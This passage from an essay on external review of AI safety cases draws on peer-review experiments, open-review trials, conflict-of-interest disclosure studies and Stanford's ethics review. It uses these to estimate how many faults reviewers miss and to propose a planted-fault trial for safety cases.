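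Other evidence also suggests that reviewers miss most faults. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers planted eight errors in a paper and no reviewer found more than five. Authors' own errors may be even harder to spot. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials.

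The reviewers in Schroter's trial may have missed less than these numbers suggest. They knew they were in a study, and some may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper. Most recommended rejection, which was correct given how flawed the papers were. On the second paper, 76% of the untrained reviewers did so, even though they had found fewer than a quarter of the serious errors.

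Partial reviews like these can be enough for a journal, because two or three serious errors are grounds to reject a paper, but an advisory reviewer can't reject a safety case. If the developer corrects the three faults the reviewer found and publishes the document, it still contains the other six, and readers may now trust it more.

Reviewers also differ widely in skill or effort. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors caught for the first paper. If every reviewer had been equally likely to catch each error, chance alone would have produced only about 1.4. Choosing a good reviewer may therefore matter more than training an average one for a day.

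A welcome conclusion can make reviewers less alert. Emerson and colleagues gave reviewers one of two versions of an invented paper. The methods were identical, but one version reported a positive result and the other found no difference between the treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the methods higher in the positive one. Someone who already believes that a model is safe might read its safety case just as forgivingly, as critics of safety cases fear. METR partly guards against this by rating the reasoning separately from the conclusion.

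### Adding a second and a third reviewer

Suppose Alder's safety case contains nine serious faults, and each reviewer catches 30% of them. One reviewer would miss 6.3 on average. If the reviewers' errors are independent, each additional reviewer catches 30% of what the others missed, so *n* reviewers together miss 9 × 0.7ⁿ faults.

In practice, reviewers will probably tend to miss the same faults, because some are easier to see than others. In Schroter's trial, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed its biased randomisation, while reviewers often missed errors about the study's context. Suppose three of Alder's faults are easy, so each reviewer has a 70% chance of catching each one, and six are hard, with a 10% chance. Each reviewer still catches 30% of the faults on average, but *n* reviewers together now miss an average of 3 × 0.3ⁿ + 6 × 0.9ⁿ faults.

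| Number of reviewers | Faults missed, independent errors | Faults missed, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

When reviewers tend to miss the same faults, three of them together still miss half. Two reviewers find nearly all the easy faults, and the third mostly finds those again.

A different kind of reviewer would help more than a third ordinary one. A specialist who finds half of the hard faults and none of the easy ones would find only three of the nine by herself, hardly more than an ordinary reviewer. But adding her to two ordinary reviewers would reduce the number of faults missed to 2.7, compared with 4.5 if the third reviewer were also ordinary. This might be why adding a statistician helped at *Medicina Clínica*.

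The detection rate comes from doctors and researchers who reviewed short papers in their spare time, sometimes on unfamiliar topics. METR had weeks and access to private evidence for each of its reviews of Anthropic's reports, so it may catch far more than 30% of faults. But a risk report can be much longer than a journal article, and it may contain faults that its author doesn't know about. Nobody can calculate METR's detection rate from its published reviews, because nobody knows how many faults it missed.

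### Signed and published reviews

The theory of advisory review predicts that publication makes authors respond to more objections. It might also make reviewers more careful or more timid. The *BMJ* tested the effect on reviewers in two randomised trials.

Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, sent each paper to two reviewers and chose at random whether the authors would learn a reviewer's name. Editors rated the reviews without knowing which group they came from. According to a summary by ASAPbio, which promotes openness in biology publishing, losing anonymity had no important effect on the quality of the reviews, the recommendations or the time reviewers took, but more reviewers declined (35% of those asked to give their names, compared with 23% of the others).

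By the second trial, *BMJ* reviewers were already signing their reports to authors. In *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers*, Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) randomly selected some of the trial's 471 reviewers to be told that their signed reports might appear on the journal's website. *Open peer review* (2011), a summary by the European science editors' association EASE, reports no important effect on quality, but warns that publication may take reviewers more time and make fewer of them willing to review. The extra time averaged about 25 minutes per review. The *BMJ* still favoured openness on ethical grounds.

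These results are mildly reassuring about freedom to publish, since reviewers who expected an audience didn't write noticeably worse reviews. However, more than half of the people the *BMJ* invited to join the second trial declined. Those who agreed had accepted that their reports might become public, so the trial couldn't measure how publication would affect a reviewer who feared it.

*BMJ* reviewers also risked less than an AI evaluator does. An author who resents a public review can't cut off the reviewer's access to future papers, but a developer can refuse to invite an evaluator again. A smaller pool of willing reviewers would also matter more in AI. If ten organisations could review Alder's safety case, then at the first trial's refusal rates six or seven would agree to sign their reviews, and seven or eight would agree to work anonymously.

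Both trials measured review quality and not how much the authors revised, so they don't test the main argument for publication, that a developer will fix more when outsiders can read the objections. To test it, a journal could tell a random half of its authors that readers will see the reviews and the first draft, then compare how many objections each group resolves.

### Admitting a conflict of interest

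An evaluator who can't avoid a conflict of interest can at least disclose it, and METR has promised to do this. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure protects people who receive advice. Students estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students examined the jar more closely and advised them.

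Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average, while those who earned more when it was high suggested about $20. When the estimators learned of the second arrangement, these conflicted advisers raised their suggestions to about $24. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off and increased their advisers' earnings.

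An adviser who knows that the listener will discount the advice has a reason to exaggerate, and may also feel freer to do so once the listener has been warned. This result is more pessimistic than Chung and Harbaugh's, in which disclosure could improve communication. Unlike the students, who met once over a jar of coins, an AI evaluator has a reputation to protect, and other experts can check parts of the work. Still, the experiment gives developers and regulators a reason to remove conflicts where they can. A board that reads "the reviewer receives free access to our models" cannot tell from that how much to discount the report's conclusion.

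### Stanford's review of AI research

The closest evidence from AI comes from a survey. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review asks researchers who apply for certain grants to describe how their projects might harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from several fields comments on the statement and may ask for changes. The researchers receive the money only after they complete the process.

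*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) describes the panel's first year, in which it reviewed 41 proposals to an AI institute at the university. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers who responded said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

The first figure is high compared with the case reports, none of which shows that outside criticism of an AI company's documents changed a safeguard or a release decision. Timing may explain part of the difference, because a researcher can easily redesign a project before it starts. A grant applicant also has less money at stake in the original plan than a company with a finished model.

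But funding depended on taking part, so the advice came with a strong incentive. The results are also self-reported. A scientist who adds one paragraph about privacy could truthfully say that the review influenced the design, and people may be polite about a process run by colleagues who help decide on their funding. There was no comparison group of similar projects without a review. To create one, Stanford could have had the panel comment on a random half of the proposals at the start and the rest six months later. It could then have compared the two groups' plans before the second half received any comments.

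### Testing the review of safety cases

None of these experiments studied AI safety cases, and some of their designs would transfer better than others. The Gujarat trial needed hundreds of plants, and the *Medicina Clínica* trial needed more than a hundred papers. There are few frontier developers, and they write too few safety cases for a trial that assigns different kinds of review to different documents.

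Schroter's design is more practical, because many reviewers can read the same document. A developer could take the safety case for a retired model, plant nine serious faults in it and give it to reviewers who don't know where the faults are. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, would list possible dangers before reading it, and the others would start with the document. This would test Leveson's claim that a safety case draws its readers into the author's way of thinking.

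Even this trial would need many people. If reviewers varied as much as those at the *BMJ*, with a standard deviation of 1.9 faults, the researchers would need about 57 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one fault, or about 15 for a difference of two. Few people have reviewed a frontier developer's safety case, but engineers from aviation or nuclear power and graduate students in machine learning could take part.

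The trial could also measure revision by giving a separate set of authors a week to respond to the reviews. Some would know that outsiders would read the objections and replies, and the others would expect both to stay private. The researchers could count how many planted faults each group repaired and how many it concealed by softening a claim. However, volunteers revising an old document would have no launch date to protect, so the researchers would learn little about expensive repairs such as Alder's filter.
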